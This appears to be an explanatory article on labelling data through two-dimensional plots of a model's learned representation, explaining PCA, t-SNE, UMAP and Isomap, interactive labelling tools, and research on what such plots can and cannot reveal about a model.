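# Inspecting and correcting a model's learned representation by labelling data on a two-dimensional plot

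## What is a learned representation, and how is it drawn in two dimensions?

Labelling data on a plot lets a person teach a machine-learning model and inspect it at the same time. A trained model turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, and inputs that the model handles alike get similar numbers. Software can reduce each list to two coordinates and draw each input as a dot. A person can then view thousands of inputs at once, see which ones lie close together, and label a whole group of dots with one gesture. The model is trained further using these labels, and the software redraws the plot.

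Many models learn from examples that people have labelled, usually one by one, which is slow and expensive. Labelling on a plot can save time and money. Unlike labelling single examples, it also lets the person see which inputs the model has grouped together, including combinations that nobody expected.

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, built a system of this kind for simulated robots. It shows the user 2,000 dots on a web page, each representing one posture of the robot. Hovering over a dot displays a picture of that posture. To teach a two-legged "cheetah" to stand on its head, for example, the user hovers over dots until the layout makes some sense, then draws a loop around a patch where the cheetah lies flat and another around a patch where it is halfway up. The user then types in the order of the patches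 from worst to best.

Users of this system rank their groups because the labels train a *reward model*, which scores how good a behaviour is. When the task is to sort inputs into categories, users name the groups instead. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier tool for this by Benedikt Grimmeisen and Andreas Theissler, whose main demonstration used handwritten digits. The user lassos a group, a model recommends a label for it, and the user deselects the dots that do not fit. In both tools, the user relies on neighbouring dots having something in common. Whether they do depends on the numbers that each dot represents and on the method that reduces them to two dimensions.

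### From an input to a list of numbers

Before a model processes it, a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 brightness values. One can plot images directly from these values, as van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) did with 400 photographs of 40 people in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. The plot grouped the photographs by person fairly well, but it split some people's photographs into two groups, usually because the person faced another way, wore glasses or had a very different expression in some of their ten photographs. A face turned left has little in common, pixel by pixel, with the same face turned right.

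A neural network with some training behind it can compute a more useful list. The part of the network that does this is the *encoder*, and the list that it produces for an input is that input's *representation*, or *embedding*. (The literature uses "embedding" for the finished two-dimensional picture as well, which causes a good deal of confusion.) In Zhang and colleagues' system the encoder turns a picture of the robot into 512 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a space of 512 dimensions, just as two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a map. This space is the *latent space*. Nobody can picture it, but distance works there as it does on paper. For two representations $a$ and $b$ with $D$ numbers each,

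$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2+\dots+(a_D-b_D)^2}.$$

With $D=2$ this is Pythagoras. Some systems measure the angle between the two lists instead, which ignores how large the numbers are overall.

Similar inputs end up close together because training favours it, directly or indirectly. In supervised training every example has a label, and the last layer of a classifier typically computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. It can give all cats a high cat score only if the encoder sends cats to one side of the latent space and dogs to another. Contrastive training adjusts distances directly and needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues take random crops of pictures of the robot, and training pulls together the representations of two crops from the same picture and pushes apart those from different pictures. Pictures that look alike end up as neighbours.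 This is one branch of self-supervised training, in which the right answers come from the data itself. Another branch hides a word in a sentence or a patch of an image and trains the model to fill it in, so inputs whose missing parts would be filled in similarly tend to get similar representations. "Similar" therefore means similar for the purposes of the training task. An encoder that has learned to tell dog breeds apart has to separate poodles from terriers, but one that has only learned to tell dogs from cats does not.

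### PCA: the directions of greatest spread

Plotting a 512-dimensional representation means reducing it to two dimensions. In their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note that this kind of reduction typically loses information and distorts the data. Projection methods differ in what they try to preserve.

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early twentieth century and is designed to preserve the spread of the data. If the representations are pictured as a cloud of points, PCA uses the direction in which the cloud is longest as the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the direction with the most remaining spread among those at right angles to the first. The plot discards all other directions. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the axes as new variables, uncorrelated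 with each other, each of which has the greatest variance still available.

In symbols, first subtract the average from every representation, so that the cloud $x_1,\dots,x_n$ sits around zero, and compute the covariance matrix

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the cloud along $v$ is $v^{\top}Sv$. This variance is largest along $v_1$, the eigenvector of $S$ with the largest eigenvalue. Among directions at right angles to $v_1$, it is largest along $v_2$, the eigenvector with the second largest eigenvalue. Input $i$ is plotted at $(v_1\cdot x_i,\; v_2\cdot x_i)$. The share of the variance that the plot keeps is the sum of the first two eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. If the first two are 6 and 2 and the total is 10, the plot keeps 80 per cent of the variance.

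PCA plots are comparatively easy to read, since each axis is a fixed direction in the latent space and the same data always give the same picture, up to a mirror image. The earliest one that de Bodt and colleagues could find dates from 1960 and shows 48 turtles by their shell measurements. PCA is less suited to labelling, because someone who wants to draw a loop around similar inputs mostly needs similar points to be close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton note that linear methods such as PCA concentrate on keeping dissimilar points far apart, and typically cannot also keep very similar points close together when the data lie on a curved surface.

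### t-SNE: keeping neighbours together

Van der Maaten and Hinton's method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), tries to preserve which points are neighbours rather than the distances between them. It converts distances into probabilities, both in the latent space and on the plot, then moves the points on the plot until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

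In the latent space, place a bell curve (a Gaussian) on point $i$ and draw a neighbour at random, with near points more likely than far ones. The probability of drawing point $j$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve. Take four points A, B, C and D in a straight row, each one unit from the next, and set the width to 1. Seen from A, the numbers are as follows.

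| Point | Distance from A | $\exp(-d^2/2)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| D | 3 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The third column adds up to 0.753, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the fourth column. D is three times as far away as B but more than fifty times less likely.

Users do not set the widths themselves. They set the *perplexity*, a smoothed count of how many neighbours each point effectively has:

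$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

The program then searches for the width that gives each point the requested perplexity, so a point in a sparse region gets a wider curve than a point in a dense one. In the example, A's perplexity is about 1.7, because B has most of the probability. Doubling the width to 2 changes the three probabilities to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 and raises the perplexity to 2.8, nearly the maximum of 3. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities for real data.

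The probability of drawing B from A generally differs from that of drawing A from B. B has two neighbours at distance 1, so with the same width A gets only 0.450 of its probability. t-SNE averages the two directions and scales the result so that all pairs together add up to 1:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

For A and B this is $(0.806+0.450)/8=0.157$.

On the plot, where the dots have positions $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the corresponding probability uses a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

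$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE uses a different curve for plot distances because a flat plot has too little room. Eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat sheet. If a plot shows the small distances correctly, far too little area is left for the points at a moderate distance. t-SNE's predecessor used a Gaussian for both the original and the plot distances, and the many weak pulls from such points crushed the dots together in the middle. The t-curve falls off far more slowly. At a plot distance of 3 its value is 0.1, compared with about 0.0001 for the older method's Gaussian. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore sit well apart with little penalty, and gaps open between the groups.

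What remains is to move the dots. t-SNE starts them at random near the centre and reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This measure penalises missing neighbours (points close in the latent space but far apart on the plot) more heavily than false ones (points close only on the plot), so minimising it puts more weight on avoiding missing neighbours. A missing neighbour with $p=0.1$ and $q=0.01$ adds 0.23 to the total. If the two values are swapped, the term is $-0.02$, so drawing distant points close together is penalised only indirectly, because it uses up probability that other pairs need.

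At each step the dots move against the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1},$$

which behaves like a set of springs. Where $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ the spring pulls the two dots together, and where it is smaller the spring pushes them apart. Suppose the four dots of the example already stand on the plot in the same even row. Then $q=0.125$ for each adjacent pair. A and B, with $p=0.157$, attract. B and C have $p=0.112$ and repel. When one works out all the forces, B moves towards A and C towards D, so a row without any gap begins to look like two pairs. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, have proved a much more general result about how little the separation on such a plot may reveal about the separation in the data.

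The method can do very well on data with real groups. When Van der Maaten and Hinton gave it 6,000 images of handwritten digits without their labels, it separated the ten digits almost perfectly. In a variant that used all 60,000 images to compute the neighbour probabilities, they classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.13 per cent using the plot's two coordinates, compared with 5.75 per cent using the original 784 pixel values. This is only one data set, with ten well-defined classes, but it shows that a two-dimensional plot can keep most of the information about which inputs belong together.

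### UMAP and Isomap

UMAP, the method that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced, has much the same aim. It links every point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, and the others get less according to how much farther away they are:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights around each point add up to $\log_2 k$, for instance 4 for 16 neighbours. If the link from $i$ to $j$ has weight $a$ and the link back has weight $b$, the two merge into one of weight $a+b-ab$; 0.8 and 0.5 make 0.9. UMAP then lays out this network on the plot. Links pull their ends together, and randomly drawn points push each other apart. A small $k$ brings out fine detail, a large one the broad arrangement.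 A second setting, the minimum distance, governs how tightly dots may pack, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially a matter of looks. They also warn that the axes of a UMAP plot have no meaning, unlike those of PCA, and that the layout differs from run to run.

*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) introduced Isomap, an older method. Its standard illustration is a Swiss roll, a rolled-up flat sheet. Two points on adjacent layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, and Isomap tries to preserve the distance along the sheet. It links each point to its near neighbours, measures the shortest path between every two points along these links, and places the dots so that straight-line distances on the plot match the path lengths as closely as possible. From 698 unordered images of a face,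 it recovered three coordinates that closely tracked the face's left–right pose, its up–down pose and the direction of the light (correlations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92).

De Bodt and colleagues list t-SNE and UMAP as tools for seeing clusters and Isomap as one for seeing continuous structure, so the choice of method affects what a labeller will find to circle. Speed also matters if the plot has to change while someone is working with it. On the laptop that McInnes and colleagues used, UMAP took 9 seconds to plot 1,797 images of digits, t-SNE took 17 and Isomap took 2, so all three can easily handle a plot of 2,000 points. With 70,000 images, UMAP took a minute and a half, t-SNE took 24 minutes, a faster version of t-SNE took about five, and Isomap did not finish.

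### The labelling loop

A user can teach a model through a plot when the plot is part of a repeated cycle: encode the inputs, project the representations, inspect the plot, label the data, update the model, and redraw. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each round starts with the robot acting partly under its current *policy*, the program that picks its movements, and partly at random so that its postures vary. A contrastive network learns from pictures of these postures and encodes each picture as 512 numbers. PCA reduces these to 50 numbers, and t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30, reduces those to the two coordinates used in the plot. The user explores the plot, lassos groups of points and ranks them. The ranking is used to train the reward model, which is then used to train the policy, and the improved policy produces the postures for the next round.

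From the second round on, the system also appends the reward model's representation to the contrastive one before it draws the plot. Two postures can then appear close together because they look alike or because the reward model represents them similarly, so the user's earlier answers affect the plot used to collect the next ones. Zhang and colleagues found that grouping became easier in later rounds because postures of similar value had moved closer together.

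The inspection step depends on human eyesight. De Bodt and colleagues attribute the appeal of scatterplots to the Gestalt principles of perception, one of which is that people see nearby things as similar. People see a clump of dots as a group without being taught, and find it hard not to.

### Who chooses the next example?

In the robot system, the user decides what to label. In the older and more common approach, *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which example the person labels next, aiming for the most accurate model from the fewest labels. *VIAL*, by Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues, sorts the selection rules into five families. The simplest is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the classifier is least sure about. If a classifier gives one image a 51 per cent chance of being a cat and another 98 per cent, the algorithm asks the person to label the first. Query by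 committee trains several classifiers and picks examples on which they disagree. A third family looks for the example whose label would change the model most, and a fourth for examples that probably belong to a class of interest. The fifth ignores the model and uses only the data, choosing examples from dense regions or far from anything already labelled. This is useful at the start, when there are no labels and so no model whose uncertainty is worth measuring, a difficulty known as the cold start problem.

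In *visual interactive labelling*, the person chooses what to label from a visual display, such as a plot of the representations. Bernard and colleagues see the weaknesses of this procedure and active learning as complementary. Active learning makes no use of the person's knowledge of the subject or ability to spot groups and outliers quickly, and the person learns little from labelling the examples it selects. A person choosing freely may learn a lot, but may also choose examples that do not produce an accurate model, or may miss whole regions of the data.

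Their VIAL process, published in a journal in 2018, is a general scheme for having both. It has six steps. The system first cleans the data and extracts features (with a neural network, the encoder does this), then trains a learning model on whatever labels exist. The next two steps run in parallel: an active-learning rule suggests candidates, and a visualisation shows the model's results so that the person can find candidates unaided. The person then labels candidates in an interface. The last step, feedback interpretation, translates what the person did into something the model can train on, and the cycle repeats. Interpretation is trivial for a category label but much less so when the person has dragged points around, because the meaning could lie in the points' exact positions, in the distances between them or in which points are now neighbours. Bernard and colleagues count three products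 of the process: the labelled data, the trained model and what the person has learned, which most accounts of active learning leave out.

Bernard and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a system by Höferlin and others for finding people in surveillance video. The user draws boxes around a few people and a few things that are not people, and the system trains a first classifier on these. The user can then pick examples from scatterplots that show which side of the classifier's boundary each one falls on, or ask for the examples the classifier is least certain about. The interface arranges the chosen images by similarity so that the user can label several at a time. The system offers both ways of choosing examples but does not really combine them. Bernard and colleagues suggest marking the uncertain examples on the scatterplots, and note that a true merger of the two strategies did not yet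 exist when they wrote.

They also thought deep neural networks were hardly feasible in such a loop, because these networks retrain slowly and need many labels at the start. Zhang and colleagues' system, four years later, avoids the second problem because contrastive training needs no labels. It does not really solve the first. Their shorter experiments took around six hours of computing, and their comparisons count only the human's time.

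### Plot, representation and model

The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $g(x)$, and the rest of the model, $h$, turns that representation into an output, $h(g(x))$. The projection method $\pi$ places the dot for $x$ at $\pi(g(x))$. The output and the dot's position are therefore computed separately from the same representation.

The plot shows the representation, which is only part of the model. Running t-SNE again from another random start moves every dot but does not change the model. Retraining $h$ alone can change the model's answers for thousands of inputs without moving any dots. Only a change in the encoder can affect both the dots and the answers, and whether a user's label changes the encoder depends on how the system feeds labels back. With t-SNE or UMAP, $\pi$ places all the inputs together rather than applying a fixed rule to each one, so each dot's position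 depends on the other inputs in the plot, and adding new inputs can move the existing dots.

The plot may show a different model from the one that the user's labels will train. In the first round of Zhang and colleagues' system, the dots come entirely from the contrastive network, which takes pictures as its input. The reward model takes joint angles, positions and velocities, and never receives the 512 numbers. A user who finds a neat group of upside-down cheetahs in that first plot has learned something about the contrastive network, but nothing yet about the reward model.

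## What can a person learn about a model from the plot?

A user can learn a lot about the model from the plot before labelling any data. Most tools let the user colour the dots, for example by true class or by the model's confidence, and open any dot to see the input behind it. The user can then look for classes that the model confuses, inputs with wrong labels, subgroups that nobody has named, and groups that share an irrelevant feature such as the background. The user needs to check each finding outside the plot, because the same pattern can have several causes.

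### What to look for, and how to check it

When an encoder does not separate two classes, their colours mix on the plot. In *Active Learning with TensorBoard Projector*, Luus, Khan and Akhalwaya (2019) measured this mixing for images of four types of blood cell. They made three-dimensional t-SNE plots and calculated how well a dot's four nearest neighbours predicted its class. With raw pixels the accuracy was 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. An encoder trained on everyday photographs raised it to 51 per cent, and further training on the blood-cell images, without labels, raised it to 96 per cent. The images were the same each time, so the mixing came from the encoder. Further training does not always help, and on images of sign language it lowered the accuracy from 84 to 76 per cent. This is perhaps because it taught the encoder to ignore rotation, when the angle of a hand can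 change a sign. A user who sees two colours mixed could test the classifier on labelled images that were not used in training, and count how often it mistakes one class for the other.

A single dot in the colour of class A deep inside the group for class B may be mislabelled. The user can open the picture to check. If it plainly shows a B, the label is wrong. If it shows an A, the label is right and the model has put the input in the wrong place.

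Consistent labelling errors can make a model fail on a whole group of images. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers to detect squares but deliberately mislabelled every training image with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The classifiers learned the error and got nearly all such images wrong. If the user colours the dots by the model's confidence in the correct class, a failure like this can show up as a patch of pale, low-confidence dots. The user would then check the training labels of similar images.

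Plumb and colleagues also used such plots to look for unnamed subgroups in real photographs, including photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. An earlier tool had suggested that an image classifier recognised tench by the hands holding them. If so, it should fail whenever nobody is holding the fish. But the plot showed that the classifier did about as well on tench in a net as on tench in someone's hands. The pale patch, where it did worse, contained tench underwater. The researchers then used more images to test whether being underwater explained the failures.

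The plot can also suggest that a model relies on the background. In one case, the model's confidence that a picture contained a baseball glove fell steadily towards a region where people had gloves but were not on a baseball field. Almost all the pictures around that region were taken on fields. Pasting the same glove onto a field and into a living room, then comparing the model's answers, would test whether the background matters. Comparing existing photographs is easier, but gloves photographed indoors may also be larger or partly hidden, which could affect the answers too.

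These patches can be hard to spot. Plumb and colleagues found that a small subgroup could appear as a tight clump or as a few scattered outliers, and that the best description of a weakness often covered several separate patches. Someone who inspects only the most obvious clump may explain the weakness too narrowly.

### From game-playing agents to maps of millions of points

Some early plots of this kind came from research on video games. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the representations of a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play Atari games by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, built an interactive tool for exploring such plots. They recorded 120,000 states per game and plotted each as a dot, based on the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Clicking a dot shows the game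 screen and a map of the pixels that most affect the network's estimate. The user can also colour the dots by that estimate, by time, or by features such as the position of the ball.

In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the groups reflected the agent's strategy, which was to dig a tunnel on the left and then keep the ball above the wall. One group revealed a bug in the game emulator that sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was finished. Colouring the points by time revealed a weakness in the agent's play. When few bricks remained, it kept returning to the same states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks. In *Pacman*, states with a valuable bonus box on screen had lower value estimates than expected. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which caps every reward at 1, so a box worth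 100 counts no more than an ordinary brick.

These findings depended on colouring the dots by the ball's position or the number of bricks, which the researchers had to write code to extract. They report that the colouring revealed patterns they could not have seen otherwise. A distinction that nobody thinks to colour by may stay hidden unless someone happens to open the right dots.

The Embedding Projector made this sort of inspection possible for almost any model. For *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) had interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and found that they wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours, find large groups, and find meaningful directions in the latent space. The tool lists the neighbours of any point the user clicks on, and offers PCA and t-SNE for the overall view. To define a direction, the user types two searches, and the program averages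 the representations that match each one and uses the line between the two averages as an axis. On a set of short email replies, this method showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending in an exclamation mark.

Liu, Jun and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Space Cartography*, took directions further. They surveyed 78 papers that interpreted latent spaces and found that most of the plots were static and made for one occasion. Their own tool lets the user collect examples of two opposing concepts, $A$ and $B$, and computes the direction from one average to the other:

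$$v=\bar{b}-\bar{a}.$$

It then checks whether $v$ represents a consistent relationship. Each pair of examples, one from $A$ and one from $B$, has a difference vector. If these vectors point in much the same direction, and are much better aligned than difference vectors between random pairs, the relationship is probably real. This check uses the original latent space, so the projection method cannot distort it as it can distort how a group looks on the plot.

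The tool also helps users avoid reading too much into single dimensions of the latent space. One can rotate the whole space, adjust the decoder to match, and get identical outputs from different dimensions. An earlier analysis of gene activity in ovarian cancer had picked out the one dimension that differed most between two subtypes. When Liu and colleagues instead used the full direction between the subtypes, they got lists of genes that overlapped poorly with the earlier ones, in several cases not at all. They lacked the means to confirm the new lists in the laboratory.

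Later tools have mostly added scale and comparison. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) computes how similar each item's representation is in two models and highlights the neighbourhoods that differ. *WizMap* (2023) summarises large maps at several levels of detail. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), built at Apple by Ren, Hohman and colleagues, draws up to 4 million dots at 60 frames per second on a laptop. It finds and names groups automatically and links the plot to charts and tables. In their example, an analyst loads almost 200,000 wine reviews, colours them by country and sees that reviews of wines from the same region tend to cluster.

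That analyst is studying wine reviews rather than a model of her own, because Embedding Atlas computes the representations with a ready-made text encoder. The older Embedding Projector displays representations that the user supplies, and can load them from saved versions of the user's own model.

Other recent tools do look inside a particular model. *LayerFlow* (2025) plots a language model's word representations layer by layer and marks where the plot may be unreliable. The paper urges caution in using visual patterns to infer what a model has learned. Latent Scope, a 2024 tool that Ren and colleagues include in their comparison, searches and groups data using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a representation as a long list of features, only a few of them active for any one input. Users can therefore search by feature as well as by overall similarity. *LatentFlow*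 (2026) draws bands between groups to show how molecules move from one group to another within a network that processes molecular structures.

### Do users understand the model better?

Few studies measure understanding. De Bodt and colleagues describe user studies of low-dimensional plots in general as relatively rare. Smilkov and colleagues report no evaluation with users. Ren and colleagues report a feature comparison and a speed test, but leave a user evaluation for later.

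The closest thing to a direct test is *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether people who look at groups of a model's errors draw correct conclusions about where it fails. Fifteen computer-science students with some background in machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Every photograph in a group contained the same kind of object, such as a giraffe, and red borders marked the ones in which the model had failed to detect it. For each group, the student described the kind of picture on which the model did badly.

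The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to test.

Some of the groups were random samples of errors. Others came from Domino, an algorithm that groups images using a separate model called CLIP. The rest came from PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' algorithm, which works on a two-dimensional projection of the model's own representation.

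| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Photographs fitting the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Yet students found both algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random ones, with no significant difference between the two algorithms. The ease of describing a group was therefore a poor guide to whether the description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

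Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a neat group can mislead. Suppose a model correctly handles 90 per cent of pictures of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may collect only the other 10 per cent. The viewer sees a group of zebras with people in which the model got every picture wrong, and concludes that it always fails on such pictures.

A plot might help here, since it can show the zebras the model handled correctly next to the others. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study saw fixed grids of photographs instead of a plot, and several asked to see more than the 20 examples on the screen. The study is therefore good evidence that people misread groups, but only indirect evidence about plots.

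There is better evidence that the plot contains useful information. In Plumb and colleagues' tests with artificial images, the PlaneSpot algorithm found an average of 88 per cent of the weaknesses the researchers had planted, compared with 43 to 79 per cent for three other algorithms. On real photographs it found 48 per cent, and the others found 9 to 38 per cent. The researchers also examined ten cases from the artificial tests in which PlaneSpot had grouped several weaknesses together, and in eight of them the weaknesses were easy to tell apart by eye. This suggests that a person could improve on the algorithm, though the researchers, unlike an ordinary user, knew where the weaknesses were. They note that no one had systematically studied the benefit of showing people the plot instead of clustering automatically.

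Most other evaluations ask users for their opinions. Participants in the *VibE* (2025) study, which tested a tool for analysing the errors of image models, felt more confident in their analysis when they could compare subgroups. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025) asked users whether they fully understood the visualisation of their model. *LatentVerse* (2026) surveyed people after they explored their own representations with the tool. These answers are useful for designing an interface, but Johnson and colleagues' results give good reason not to treat them as a measure of understanding. The pilot study in *LatentGandr* (2026) does objectively measure how closely users of an image generator could reproduce a target picture. This tests how well people can steer a model, which is related to predicting its behaviour but is a different skill.

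### What the model encodes and what it uses

The main objection to inspecting a model this way is that a group in the representation does not show that the model uses the distinction when it decides. Suppose a representation has three numbers and the model computes its score as

$$h(z)=2z_1+0z_2+10z_3.$$

The most visible differences on a plot may not be the ones that affect the model's output. Suppose one group of inputs lies around $(1,0,0)$ and another around $(1,6,0)$. A plot would probably show two clear groups, but both score 2, because the model encodes the difference between them but does not use it to compute the score. An input at $(1,0,0.5)$ lies so close to the first group that a user would hardly notice it, yet it scores 7.

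Zahavy and colleagues found a more complicated case in *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for air. If it surfaces without a diver on board, it loses a life. On the plot, states with a collected diver formed their own groups. Having a diver did not raise the network's estimate of future reward, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. But the agent had learned not to surface completely without a diver, and after collecting one it went up for air when its oxygen ran low. The distinction seems to have affected when the agent surfaced, even though it hardly affected the reward estimate. Checking only one of a model's outputs can therefore miss a distinction that the model uses.

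The usual way to check whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. One can edit the input, as with the baseball glove, or the representation itself. For a direction $v$ from the plot, the second test compares $h(g(x))$ with $h(g(x)+tv)$ for various step sizes $t$. If the output never changes, the model is not using that direction, at least for those inputs.

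Liu and colleagues describe a student who studied a model that generates emoji. She defined a direction from male faces to female faces. Moving the average male face along it made the hair longer, so she guessed that the model represented gender as hair length. The same step also gave longer hair to a male health worker and to a man in a turban, without altering the turban. These results supported her guess, but the step left the plain "man" emoji almost unchanged and failed on a full-length dancing man. She concluded that the direction only added dark pixels in certain places and did not represent gender or hair as such.

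Interventions can also mislead because an edited input or representation may be unlike any that occurred in training. The model's response may then reflect how unusual the edit is. Smaller edits reduce this problem, but they may not reveal a distinction that the model uses only past some threshold.

Retraining avoids unnatural inputs because the new model learns without the suspect feature. Zahavy and colleagues proposed this for *Breakout*. After the agent clears the first wall, a second one appears, and only the score on the screen is different. The best agents of the time reached about 450 of the 896 available points, roughly the value of one wall. The pixel maps showed that the displayed score influenced the network's estimates, so the researchers suspected that the agent's play depended on the score and that it could not handle the second wall. They suggested training an agent that never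 sees the score, but did not report doing so.

Success on the second wall would support their suspicion. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the new agent might have learned to rely on something else. Retraining produces a different model, so its behavior without a feature is only indirect evidence of how the original model used that feature.

Whether the model uses the differences between groups matters less if the aim is to improve it. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) notes that networks trained on broad classes can carry information about unlabelled subclasses. Its algorithm, GEORGE, finds groups in the representation and retrains the model to reduce the average error on the worst-performing group. The groups can help even if the original model ignored the differences between them, as long as they pick out inputs it performs badly on.

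## Can the plot show groups that the model does not have, and do people believe them?

A group on the plot helps a labeller only if its points also lie close together in the latent space. No projection method can guarantee this. Points may be false neighbours, which are close only on the plot, or missing neighbours, which are close only in the latent space.

In batch labelling, false neighbours put inputs inside the user's loop that the model represents quite differently, so these inputs may get the wrong label. Missing neighbours split one group into several, so the user may label the same thing several times, or label one piece and never find the others. Missing neighbours can also create groups that the model does not have, because an even cloud of points looks like two groups when the plot splits it in two.

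### Why two dimensions are too few

In a latent space of 512 dimensions, a hub point can have 512 others around it, each one unit away along a different axis. By Pythagoras, these others are 1.41 units from each other. If points closer than 1.2 units count as neighbours, the hub has 512 neighbours, and no two of them are neighbours of each other. On a flat plot, a hub can have at most five such neighbours. With six, two of them must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the hub, so they are at least as close to each other as the farther one is to the hub. The plot must either show those two as false neighbours or place one of them too far from the hub, which makes it a missing neighbour.

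Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this into a general result. They write $u\sim v$ when two points are neighbours in the data, and ask whether there is some distance $r$ on the plot for which

$$u\sim v\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert y_u-y_v\rVert<r,\qquad u\not\sim v\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert y_u-y_v\rVert\ge\alpha r.$$

A pair that breaks the first condition is a missing neighbour, and a pair that breaks the second is a false neighbour. With $\alpha=1$, a reader could recover all the neighbour relations by measuring distances on the plot. Smaller values of $\alpha$ allow some overlap but still limit how many neighbours the hub can have. At $\alpha=0.5$, it can have at most 25.

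Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost every possible pattern of neighbours among $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed to represent it grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. This typically holds even when the points form clear groups. The constants are loose, and with $\alpha=1$ their formula rules out a two-dimensional plot only above about a million points. For ordinary Euclidean space, they cite a much stronger result from 1989 that almost every pattern needs at least $n/15$ dimensions, which means at least 134 for 2,000 points.

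Real encoders do not produce random patterns. In a random pattern, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, which no sensible definition of "neighbour" would give. Some simple patterns, such as points along a line or around a ring, fit on a flat sheet without error. The theorems imply that a real plot very likely has errors, but they give no estimate of how many.

### Strong groups, weak groups, same plot

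t-SNE has a more specific weakness. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data with well-separated groups, one can build a second data set in which the same groups are barely separated, and t-SNE will produce exactly the same plots for both. A viewer therefore cannot judge from the plot how well separated the groups are.

To state this exactly, they measure separation with the *silhouette score*. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from point $i$ to the other members of its group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

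$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

The average over all points, $\bar S$, is 1 when each group sits on a single spot. It is around 0 when points are about as far from their own group as from the next one. Write $T_\rho(X)$ for all the plots on which t-SNE can come to rest, given data $X$ and perplexity $\rho$. The theorem is that for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 there is an "impostor" data set $X_\varepsilon$ with

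$$\bar S(X_\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\,\bar S(X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_\rho(X_\varepsilon)=T_\rho(X)\ \text{ for every }\rho.$$

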